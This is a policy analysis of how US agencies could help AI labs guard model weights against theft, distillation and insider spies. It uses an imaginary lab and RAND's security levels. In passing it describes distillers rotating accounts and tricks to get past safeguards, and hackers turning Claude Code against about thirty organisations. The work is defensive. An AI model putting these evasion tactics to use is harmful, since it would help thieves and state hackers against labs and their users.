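None of the seven has reached the third stage. This is only weak evidence against them, because most are less than a year old and successes of this kind tend to stay secret.

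### The NSA's centre and its missing partners

General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, announced the AI Security Center in 2023. According to SecurityWeek, the announcement followed an NSA study that identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. Nakasone wanted the center to draw on foreign intelligence and work closely with industry, but to secure the AI systems of the government and defence suppliers.

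The center's public output is mostly written advice. In May 2025, for example, it and other agencies published guidance on protecting the data used in AI systems, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*. Such guidance is useful to a hospital or a bank that is starting to use AI, but Larkfield, the imaginary lab, builds the models and probably knows most of it already.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 made the center, still under its old name, the channel for the new partnerships with AI companies. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), a law firm's publication, explains that an executive order on September 29 directed agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The center's web page now uses the new name, but its stated purpose is almost the same as in 2023. The NSA lists theft among the dangers it wants to protect AI systems from, so guarding a lab's weights would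 fit the center's work.

The page invites companies to become partners but doesn't list any. The deadline for the NSPM-11 partnerships passed on October 3, apparently without any agency or lab announcing one. The partnerships may be late, or they may be secret, as the NSA's 2010 agreement with Google was. A lab might also keep a partnership quiet if its foreign customers would dislike it.

The NSA has been more open about what it wants from the labs. Its deputy director said in August that talks with developers were under way and that the agency wanted access to "all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He was discussing the government's new voluntary programme for testing models, and did not say which companies had joined. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also has agreements with Google DeepMind,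 Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

These tests examine what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone attack a power grid, but not whether a spy could steal the model. They could add to the risk of theft if Larkfield installs the model on NSA machines, because the agency would then hold a copy. Larkfield could instead let the testers question the model through its own service. A lab that joins a testing programme should settle in writing which of these arrangements "access" means.

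### A sharing centre that hasn't opened and a clearinghouse that has

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration proposed that Homeland Security set up and lead the AI-ISAC (short for AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center), through which AI companies would warn each other about attacks. In February 2026, CISA's head of cybersecurity said there was no timeline for setting it up, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. The center probably still hadn't opened by August, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that the AI sector lacked ways to share information.

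The delay isn't surprising, given how many people CISA had lost. The delay matters because companies in the same sector often hear of a threat before commercial providers do. If hackers broke into another lab through a particular cloud service, an AI-ISAC could tell Larkfield to check its own account there.

The vulnerability clearinghouse has progressed further and launched in July 2026. An executive order of June 2 had proposed it as a voluntary effort, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell. It is needed because AI models can find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and someone has to get these flaws to the right software makers before attackers discover them too. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws.

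The clearinghouse mainly benefits the people and companies who use the software, including Larkfield. If it gets a flaw repaired in the program that lets Larkfield's engineers work from home, an intruder has one fewer way to reach the weights. The repair doesn't protect against a stolen password or a bribed engineer. A collection of unrepaired flaws is also a tempting target, so the clearinghouse's value to Larkfield depends partly on how well officials guard that collection.

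### What the distillation advisory told the labs

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of training their models on answers from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the advisory the government's most detailed public account of the practice.

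The labs already knew much of this because they were the victims. OpenAI and Microsoft had accused DeepSeek soon after it released its R1 model in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks, and Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the security and law site Lawfare. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a legitimate heavy user might also reach, and this helps explain why such accounts are hard to detect individually.

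The White House made the same general accusation in April, in a memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes the memo's claims about proxy accounts and tricks to get past safeguards. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* reported that the White House also promised in the memo to share information with American AI companies. The September advisory is the most visible result.

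It mainly adds a view across companies. Anthropic can see suspicious questions put to Claude, but not those the same people put to OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. The agencies listed which American models each Chinese company had used, and roughly what for. StepFun, for instance, used several versions of Claude and GPT to improve its own model's coding. The agencies also described how the distillers spread their requests over cloud providers, resellers and shared premium subscriptions, and how their software automatically switches to another route when a lab blocks one.

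The agencies recommended that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful as training material. But they also reported that the distillers check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. The alterations would have to pass those checks and still make the answers less effective for training.

Altered answers could also hurt honest customers. Suppose Larkfield has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to distillers, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags half a per cent of everyone else. It would catch 21,600 distillers and flag almost 50,000 innocent customers, who would get worse answers without knowing why. Larkfield could reserve the altered answers for flagged accounts that also share a payment card or a network route with known distillers, and information from other labs would help it find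 those links.

It's hard to say how much of the advisory was new to the labs' security teams, because agencies may have told them some of it privately, and Kratsios had already said publicly that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Some of the advisory's details also seem inconsistent. The agencies said DeepSeek's activity took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free. These slips don't refute the main accusation, which matches what the labs had reported themselves, but a lab should check the lists against its own logs before acting on them.

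### Why stopping distillation is a different job

Distillation takes time because the distiller still has to train an imitation of the model. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites congressional testimony by Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that several large AI companies set up to work on safety and security. He said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. Someone who steals the weights avoids the delay of training an imitation. The thief could also take a model that the lab has never released, which a distiller would be unable to query.

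If competitors can come close to any public model within half a year, keeping that model's weights secret preserves only a few months of advantage, which weakens the case for a lab to spend heavily on protecting them. But a few months is a long time in AI at present. The labs' strongest models are also often unavailable to outsiders, so competitors can't use distillation as a substitute for stealing those models' weights.

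The two kinds of attack also leave different evidence. Distillation leaves odd patterns in customer accounts, while theft leaves traces in a lab's internal network or in an employee's behaviour. If the advisory eventually reduces distillation, that will show that agencies can help labs recognise fraudulent customers, but it will show little about whether agencies can help labs keep out a foreign intelligence service.

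### What labs give the agencies

Labs also share information with the government. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described how hackers used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It noticed them in mid-September, and over the next ten days it closed their accounts, warned the organisations affected and worked with the authorities.

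In this case, a lab could watch a state's hackers at work because they were using its product. An agency might have waited months for a victim to find the traces. The episode suggests that labs have valuable information to trade, though it doesn't show a lab protecting its weights, since the hackers weren't trying to steal Claude's. An agency that wants to know what Chinese hackers ask Claude to do has a reason to treat Anthropic well, even if the lab refuses to install a sensor or keeps investigators out of its network.

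In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, started exchanging information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. FDD wrote that the companies announced this and planned to report publicly on Chinese attempts to steal their technology, but Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* attributed the news to unnamed sources, with OpenAI confirming its own part. The arrangement is between the labs and is not a channel to the NSA or FBI, though the government benefits when the labs publish what they find. OpenAI has also written to Congress about DeepSeek.

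It also seems quite limited. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had been cautious even in discussing how to *identify* distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it, because they feared breaking antitrust law. The agencies' advisory recommends that companies compare activity across model providers, the sort of cooperation that worries the companies' lawyers. The Forum's members also don't include SpaceXAI, a leading developer, or any start-ups.

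### A hearing and an accord

On July 21, 2026, former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). One witness was David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith argued that labs face states with "capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match".

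Feith proposed a lasting "security compact". The government would give labs classified warnings, quick help after a break-in, and support with investigations and vetting. In return, labs would have to meet serious standards for controlling access to sensitive systems, monitoring those systems, securing their suppliers and responding to incidents. The government would offer younger companies voluntary help once their technology became important enough to attract spies, and would later impose stronger obligations on those that accepted classified information or sensitive contracts.

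This arrangement would come with conditions, and Larkfield would want to know who decides whether it has met them. An official who can withhold warnings because Larkfield's monitoring falls short has some leverage over how Larkfield runs its network. But a secret warning is no use to a lab that can't act on it, so it is reasonable to expect some competence in return.

Feith said Washington "should establish" channels for classified sharing, which suggests that in July they either didn't exist or depended on a few personal contacts. He no longer works in government, so he may not know about every secret arrangement. He also wanted a founder who faces a sophisticated intrusion to know whom to call, since many agencies offer help.

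On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, agreeing to a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 3, gave the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

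These are promises by companies rather than offers of help from agencies, but they could still protect weights if the standards cover theft. An outside auditor might discover that forty people at Larkfield can copy the weights when only six need to, and a lab that has promised the White House an audit would find it awkward to ignore the result. But an auditor could also check only whether the models behave safely, and not who can copy them. The auditor's report would also describe Larkfield's weak points, so it matters who receives it.

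The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, set these dates. Geller reported that its job includes dealing with civil society groups as well as companies. If it becomes the labs' main contact in government, it could spare them from negotiating with five agencies separately. It could also put one office in charge of both offering help to companies and making demands of them, which would make it harder for a lab to accept the help without thinking about the demands.

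### Three designs for something more permanent

ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* urges the president to add AI to the 16 sectors the federal government recognises as critical infrastructure, which include power, water and banking. A lead agency would then coordinate the sector's protection, and the intelligence agencies would assess threats to it and share what the law allows. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that ARI favours CISA as the lead agency because it already manages eight sectors and is used to working across departments.

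Johnson reported that the designation brings federal services, often free, including incident response and tailored threat intelligence. Agencies ration these services, so a place on the list could help Larkfield get them sooner. But ARI's definition of the sector also includes chip factories, data centres and cloud platforms, so many other firms would be on the list too.

This plan also relies the most on compulsion. It would bring AI companies under the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, and ARI wants Congress to have CISA set up a task force to audit data centres and develop "enforceable security standards" with the companies. If those standards are good, they might protect the weights more than any briefing would. They would also give officials authority over how a lab protects its systems, though not over who may use its models.

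AI may not be added to the list. The government passed over the space industry and the bioeconomy when it renewed the list in 2024. ARI responds that those industries already had regulators, or had risks much like other sectors', whereas AI has unusual dangers and no comparable regulator. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to end up on the list in some form, but predicted that departments would fight over which one leads.

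Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, proposed a new AI Threat Fusion Center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). Government and companies would share classified information with each other through the center. Companies would report signs of suspicious activity and foreign targeting, but would not hand over identifiable customer records or trade secrets. They would also help govern the center, which would be separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement. Firewalls would stop officials from using a company's reports to punish it.

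Of the three designs, this one deals most directly with a lab's fear of what an agency might do with its information. But the firewalls would need careful drafting. If Larkfield reports that someone has copied its weights, it wants the FBI to pursue the thief, so the rules would have to protect the company that reports without protecting anyone on its staff who helped the thief.

Hersman also acknowledges that only US citizens could get clearances and that the process would stay slow. The center would rely on a small core of cleared staff and give everyone else less secret versions of its reports. Her main concern is the misuse of models, starting with biological weapons, so protecting weights might have to come later. *After Mythos*, from another policy institute, IAPS, proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the hub for information on AI risks instead of creating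 a new body.

The third approach leaves the work mainly to the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues for building on existing ways of sharing information. On July 23, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to remove the antitrust obstacle, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information or help each other against a list of AI dangers, including theft and distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. A company that relied on this protection would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for that purpose. (The authors of the Just Security article wrote an earlier proposal on the subject, and their institute advised the bill's sponsors.)

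The case for the bill is stronger for distillation than for break-ins. While the 2015 information-sharing law is in force, it already lets competitors exchange a hacker's address or a malicious file without breaking antitrust law. If labs aren't doing this, fear of antitrust suits can't be the whole reason. The article concedes that competition and personal rivalries may play a part, and no statute will remove those. The bill would add more where it is unclear whether the 2015 law applies, such as when labs share information about suspicious customers or agree to withhold a model so that distillers can't reach it.

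Suppose a foreign service breaks into a rival lab on Monday from a newly rented server, and plans to use the same server against Larkfield on Wednesday. If the two labs' security teams talk to each other, Larkfield can block the server on Monday night. The 2022 reporting law would allow the rival 72 hours, so a report that met the deadline could still reach CISA a day too late. Hersman's center might warn Larkfield even earlier if the NSA had seen the service preparing the attack the week before and officials could turn that secret into a plain warning in time. The three approaches are compatible, and direct sharing between labs needs no new agency.

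## FBI counterintelligence outreach and its effect on whom labs hire

Larkfield can block a hacker's server if another lab shares its address, but this doesn't help against an engineer who has permission to open the weights file and secretly works for a foreign government. The FBI hunts foreign spies inside the United States, so it is the agency most likely to know about such a person. Its warnings, and the fear of them, can change whom a lab employs and whom it trusts with the weights.

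### How the FBI approaches companies

An agent from a nearby field office usually gets to know a company's security staff first, so that each side knows whom to call. The agent may then brief employees on how foreign services recruit. Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division, described current methods in a recent bureau video summarised by the law firm Steptoe. A foreign intelligence officer sets up an online consultancy with AI-generated staff, pays an engineer for a harmless research paper, and later asks for something confidential. Other operatives apply for remote jobs under stolen American identities, while an accomplice in the United States supplies the computer and hides their location.

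A briefing like this singles out nobody, and it tells Larkfield little that its security staff couldn't read elsewhere.

A warning about a particular employee is much more useful. The best-known example is Twitter's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* describes charges against two employees for giving Saudi officials private information about Twitter users. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about one of them, Ali Alzabarah, in late 2015. Twitter questioned and suspended him, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day.

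Twitter cut off the suspect's access, but prosecutors lost their defendant. Larkfield could face the same conflict. The FBI may want to leave a suspect in his job for three months to find out who is paying him, while Larkfield would want to end his access to the model weights the same day. Larkfield has the better argument because the suspect could copy the weights within hours, but it can act only if the FBI has told it his name.

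Several rules limit what agents may tell an employer:

- They can give classified details only to someone with a clearance, which Larkfield's head of personnel may not have.
- They generally can't reveal what a grand jury is hearing.
- The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what they may disclose from files on US citizens and permanent residents, though it has exceptions.

The Privacy Act mostly doesn't cover people on temporary visas, so an FBI agent may find it easier to pass on a suspicion about a foreign engineer than about an American one. A lab that received only the suspicions that are easy to share would get a distorted picture of which staff are risky.

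Much of this comes from other industries.

| Kind of contact | Public evidence from AI labs | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| General briefing on recruitment | No detailed account | FBI briefings at many companies |
| Investigation after a company calls | Google and OpenAI | Many trade-secret cases |
| Warning about a named employee | None | Twitter in 2015 |
| Government help with vetting | Offered in NSPM-11 | Cleared defence contractors |

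A warning about a named employee would normally stay secret, so the empty entry doesn't mean that no lab has received one.

### The Google and OpenAI cases

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reported that the government classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the supercomputers it builds from them. The case concerned the systems used to train models rather than model weights.

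While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in Shanghai and told investors that he could replicate Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the city's government.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

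Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding's total sentence was one day less than a year. He also received two years of supervision and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is strong evidence that an employee can keep taking a lab's secrets for almost a year, but it offers only weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service was behind the theft.

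A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because Ding began copying files three years later, when a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. A check in 2023 might have found his own company. According to the 2024 indictment, Google learned in December 2023 that he had presented the company at an investor conference in Beijing, and then found in its records that he had uploaded the files. Google didn't need secret intelligence for either discovery, though an agency watching Chinese talent programmes might have noticed him sooner.

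OpenAI staff found a recording device on September 30, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company used its own models to study the device, concluded that a particular engineer had planted it, and called the FBI. OpenAI also put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. FBI agents arrested him nine days after the discovery. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

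The engineer, a Saudi citizen, has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors said that the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and baby, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. His lawyer replied that the officer was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report, relays both accounts from the Wall Street Journal.

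On November 24 a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating (凤凰网, *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审*, 2026). The trial is due in January.

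In both cases the company identified the employee and the government then prosecuted him. The FBI can search a home and make an arrest, which a lab can't, but neither case is an example of the FBI warning a lab about an employee in time to prevent a theft. If Larkfield has money for only one improvement, the two cases are a reason to choose better records of who copies what over better screening of applicants.

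### Senators count nationals, and labs hire former spies

On April 29, 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces their nine questions. The senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them have privileged access to weights, and how that number has changed. They also asked which jobs are so sensitive that the company closes them to Chinese nationals.

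The senators cited Ding's conviction, which at that point still included the espionage counts. They also relied on a 2025 report that China's security ministry targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that employees with family or money in China are especially easy to pressure. If that is right, the US government may do better to protect a Chinese engineer at Larkfield from Beijing than to treat her as a suspect. A warning from the FBI that someone has threatened her parents could help her as well as the lab.

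The senators' letters are requests, not subpoenas. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* noted that the senators also asked what government support would be useful. But asking for a count by nationality puts pressure on labs to hire fewer Chinese nationals, even if nobody intends it. If Larkfield reports 40 Chinese nationals this year and 60 next year, it will probably have to explain the increase. It probably won't have to explain a fall to 20, even if it lost its best researchers. The senators' question about how many people of any nationality can access the weights is better, because a lab can improve its answer by removing unnecessary access.

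Labs have also hired people who used to do this work for the government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025. Paul Nakasone, the former NSA chief who announced the agency's AI centre, sits on OpenAI's board.

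A former officer knows how spy recruiters work and which official to call. She can't lawfully look someone up in her old agency's files, so hiring her doesn't give her employer the secret information in them. Her old contacts might also make it harder for her employer to refuse an agency's informal request, though no public evidence shows this happening at a lab.

Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that people seeking jobs under false identities have targeted it and will continue to do so. It also warned that foreign states or competitors could pressure employees after they join. These problems need different safeguards. In-person interviews and careful identity checks may stop a false applicant, but an honest employee who is first blackmailed years after joining will already have passed the hiring screening.

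### A recommendation without reasons

NSPM-11 doesn't describe what officials who help with vetting would check or what they would tell the lab. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that the government keep sensitive counterintelligence findings to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access.

Suppose Larkfield wants to promote an engineer to the team that moves weights between data centres. She agrees to the check, and officials compare her details with their records. They discover that a man she meets every month, who she thinks is a venture capitalist, is a foreign intelligence officer. They know this from an intercepted phone call, so they tell Larkfield only that they advise against giving her access.

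No employer could have found this out, because commercial investigators can look up debts, lawsuits and company directorships but can't tap a foreign officer's phone. If the warning is correct, it may prevent a theft that Larkfield's network defences would miss, because the engineer would have used her own login.

Now suppose the officials have confused the engineer with another woman whose Chinese name is spelled the same in English. Larkfield receives the same message, so it can't tell the two cases apart, and the engineer can't correct an error that nobody will describe to her. An applicant for a government clearance normally has more protection, since a 1995 executive order requires a written explanation, as detailed as security allows, and a chance to reply and appeal.

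The agency has no authority over the appointment, and Larkfield can legally ignore its advice, but in practice the recommendation is close to a veto. To hire the candidate, Larkfield's security chief would have to sign a document giving her access to the model weights against federal advice. If the weights later leaked, that document would end his career. He has little to lose by refusing her, because few people will ever hear about the good work she might have done.

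A few terms would make the advice easier to question. The agency could name the broad category of concern, such as money, foreign contacts or identity, without revealing its source. A second official who hadn't seen the first decision could review disputed cases, and a cleared lawyer could argue for the employee without telling her the secret information. Officials could also state how confident they are, since Larkfield might accept a 10 per cent risk in someone who tests chatbots but not in someone who can copy the model.

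A spy service could steal the results of these checks from the agency, just as it could steal sensor records. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office, and officials blamed China. A file listing which Larkfield engineers can copy the weights, along with their debts and relatives abroad, would help a spy service decide whom to recruit and how. The lab should give an agency only the names that need checking, and ask it to delete the results when an employee leaves.

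### Background reports and discrimination

Most of the leading labs have their headquarters in California. According to Just Security, state law there requires an employer that obtains a background report from an outside investigator to tell the person being investigated in writing what the investigation covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

These rules cause problems in espionage cases. If a firm reports to Larkfield that an applicant's former supervisor works for a foreign intelligence service, the applicant may read the report and warn him. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that the law can keep companies from checking for foreign influence at all. But the same rules would have let the engineer with the common name discover the mistake.

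Government vetting could avoid part of this difficulty, because the lab would never hold a report containing the sensitive findings. Just Security also suggests that Congress override the disclosure rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. Either approach would remove the employee's best way to find an error, so it would be reasonable to require an independent review.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject people because of their race or national origin. A lab can't turn away an American whose parents came from Shanghai on the theory that her relatives make her a risk. Title VII has an exception for jobs with a security requirement under a statute or executive order, but voluntary advice under NSPM-11 may not count as a requirement. Immigration law also protects citizens, refugees and some permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship, but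 it doesn't protect most engineers on temporary work visas.

A secret recommendation could make a hiring decision hard to defend in court. If a rejected engineer sues, Larkfield has to explain its decision, and its only evidence may be one sentence from an agency that refuses to testify. If nine of the ten people the agency advised against were of Chinese descent, the lab, which never saw the agency's reasons, would be the defendant.

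Export rules sometimes require a lab to consider nationality. When a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. The government applied such controls to two Anthropic models for two weeks in June 2026, which cut off the company's own foreign staff. Just Security reports that officials had earlier discussed barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, an idea the industry resisted.

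Even military export rules let some foreign companies screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing business ties or dealings with government agents, rather than rely on nationality alone. Just Security recommends this approach for labs, with stricter checks for people with more access. The numbers for Larkfield in the table are invented.

| Access | Larkfield employees | Check |
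|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 1,700 | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of weapons and hacking skills | 260 | A review of foreign contacts |
| Moving raw weights or disabling safeguards | 40 | A detailed questionnaire, a review of finances and foreign influence, and continuous checks |

Scaling the checks to employees' access prevents many false accusations. Suppose two of Larkfield's 2,000 employees work for a foreign service, and the strictest check flags 90 per cent of such people and 3 per cent of everyone else. Checking all staff would flag about 60 innocent people to catch one or two spies. Checking only the 40 who can move model weights would flag about one innocent person. This might miss a spy who works in the canteen, but to reach the weights that spy would still have to get past someone with access.

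The plan works only if the 40 are the only people who can reach the weights. If 300 others can borrow an administrator's password, Larkfield has not vetted most of the people with access.

### What happened to scientists during the China Initiative

The Justice Department ran its China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022. It aimed to prosecute economic espionage, but several of its best-known cases accused professors of hiding Chinese funding on grant forms, and some of those cases failed. The initiative is the best available example of how scientists react when the government looks for spies among them.

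Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, and thinking about leaving is far short of doing so. But publication records in the same study showed a steady rise in the number of scientists moving from American to Chinese institutions, though better pay and laboratories in China could explain some of that rise.

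A 2021 survey by Lee and Li at the University of Arizona, with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, had 1,949 respondents. Among scientists of Chinese descent, 50.7 per cent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 11.7 per cent of the other respondents. A general dislike of officials among academics therefore doesn't fully explain the fear.

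*The impact of U.S.–China tensions on U.S. science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) tracked the output of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. During that period, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, began investigating researchers' foreign ties. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially when the comparison accounted for how influential their papers were. Data on output are better evidence of real harm than a survey of scientists' feelings, though the pandemic may have disrupted work with China more than work with Europe.

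All three studies are about universities, and some of their findings won't apply to labs. Larkfield's engineers don't fill in federal grant forms, and they earn far more than professors, which gives them a reason to stay. But many have visas that depend on their jobs. An engineer who loses access to the weights after a secret recommendation may soon lose her job, and then has little time to find another before she must leave the country. Labs also recruit from the universities where this fear has spread, so some candidates may never apply.

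Even a modest effect on hiring could hurt labs, because so much of the talent comes from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a finding that 38 per cent of researchers who published at top AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China. If vetting discouraged one in ten of the foreign-born or foreign-educated group, a lab would lose about 7 per cent of the leading researchers it could hire. Some might then work for a Chinese competitor, which would gain their knowledge without stealing it.

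Careful vetting might also reduce fear, because a Chinese engineer may prefer a check she can pass if the alternative is a ban on Chinese nationals. The effects of the China Initiative don't settle this, because under it the government prosecuted people rather than offering employers help. Labs could find out by recording how many candidates withdraw after learning about a check, and comparing that with withdrawals from similar jobs that don't require one.

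### Whether influence over staff reaches the weights

An agency that advises on 40 people does not hold the weights or have authority over them, and an engineer who passes its check still works for Larkfield. The power to exclude people is also much weaker than the power to appoint them. If officials advise against two of 50 candidates, Larkfield can choose freely among the other 48.

Officials gain more influence as they reject more candidates. If they advised against 45 of the 50, they would nearly be choosing the team. They could also use the check for purposes unrelated to espionage. For example, they might advise against an engineer who had publicly opposed military uses of AI, and Larkfield would be unable to tell whether the reason was her politics or her contacts. Colleagues who suspected it was her politics might keep quiet about military contracts. The agency would then have leverage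 over how the lab uses its models, even without access to the weights.

Unexplained vetting is riskier for a lab's independence than an FBI briefing or a warning about one named person, which Larkfield can check against its own records. The risk isn't worth taking for most jobs, but it probably is for the few people who can copy a whole model, provided Larkfield selects the jobs, makes the final decision, and can stop asking for advice without losing other help. Larkfield should also require two people to approve any copy of the weights, so that one wrong decision about an employee, by the lab or the agency, isn't enough to allow a theft.

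Larkfield can check whether the agency's hiring advice has become a veto by counting how often it follows that advice. If Larkfield has disagreed with three of 20 recommendations and the agency still works with the lab, the decision is still Larkfield's. If it has followed all 20, either the agency's advice is very good or Larkfield's staff are afraid to disagree, and the lab should have someone independent review a few of the rejections.

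## Which attack routes government help could close

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, lists 38 routes to a lab's weights, including bribing an engineer, and sorts attackers into five classes. RAND assessed what each class could do and then worked out what a lab would need to stop it. The same reasoning can show which routes each form of help in NSPM-11 would make harder, and what an agency would need from the lab in return.

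### RAND's routes and security levels

RAND groups the 38 routes into nine categories, including stolen logins, software flaws, suppliers, physical entry and human spies. A few are extreme, such as an armed break-in, but most are more ordinary. For example, the breach of the password company LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. RAND included a route if it found a real attack that had used it, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

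The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation using it was to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. Eight of the routes were probably feasible for states but out of reach for criminals and lone hackers, so a lab that prepares only for criminals could overlook them.

RAND used these scores to build five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

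| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A second login step, and records of who opens sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, and reviews by outside testers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of defence |
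| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A network with no outside connection, and eight independent layers |

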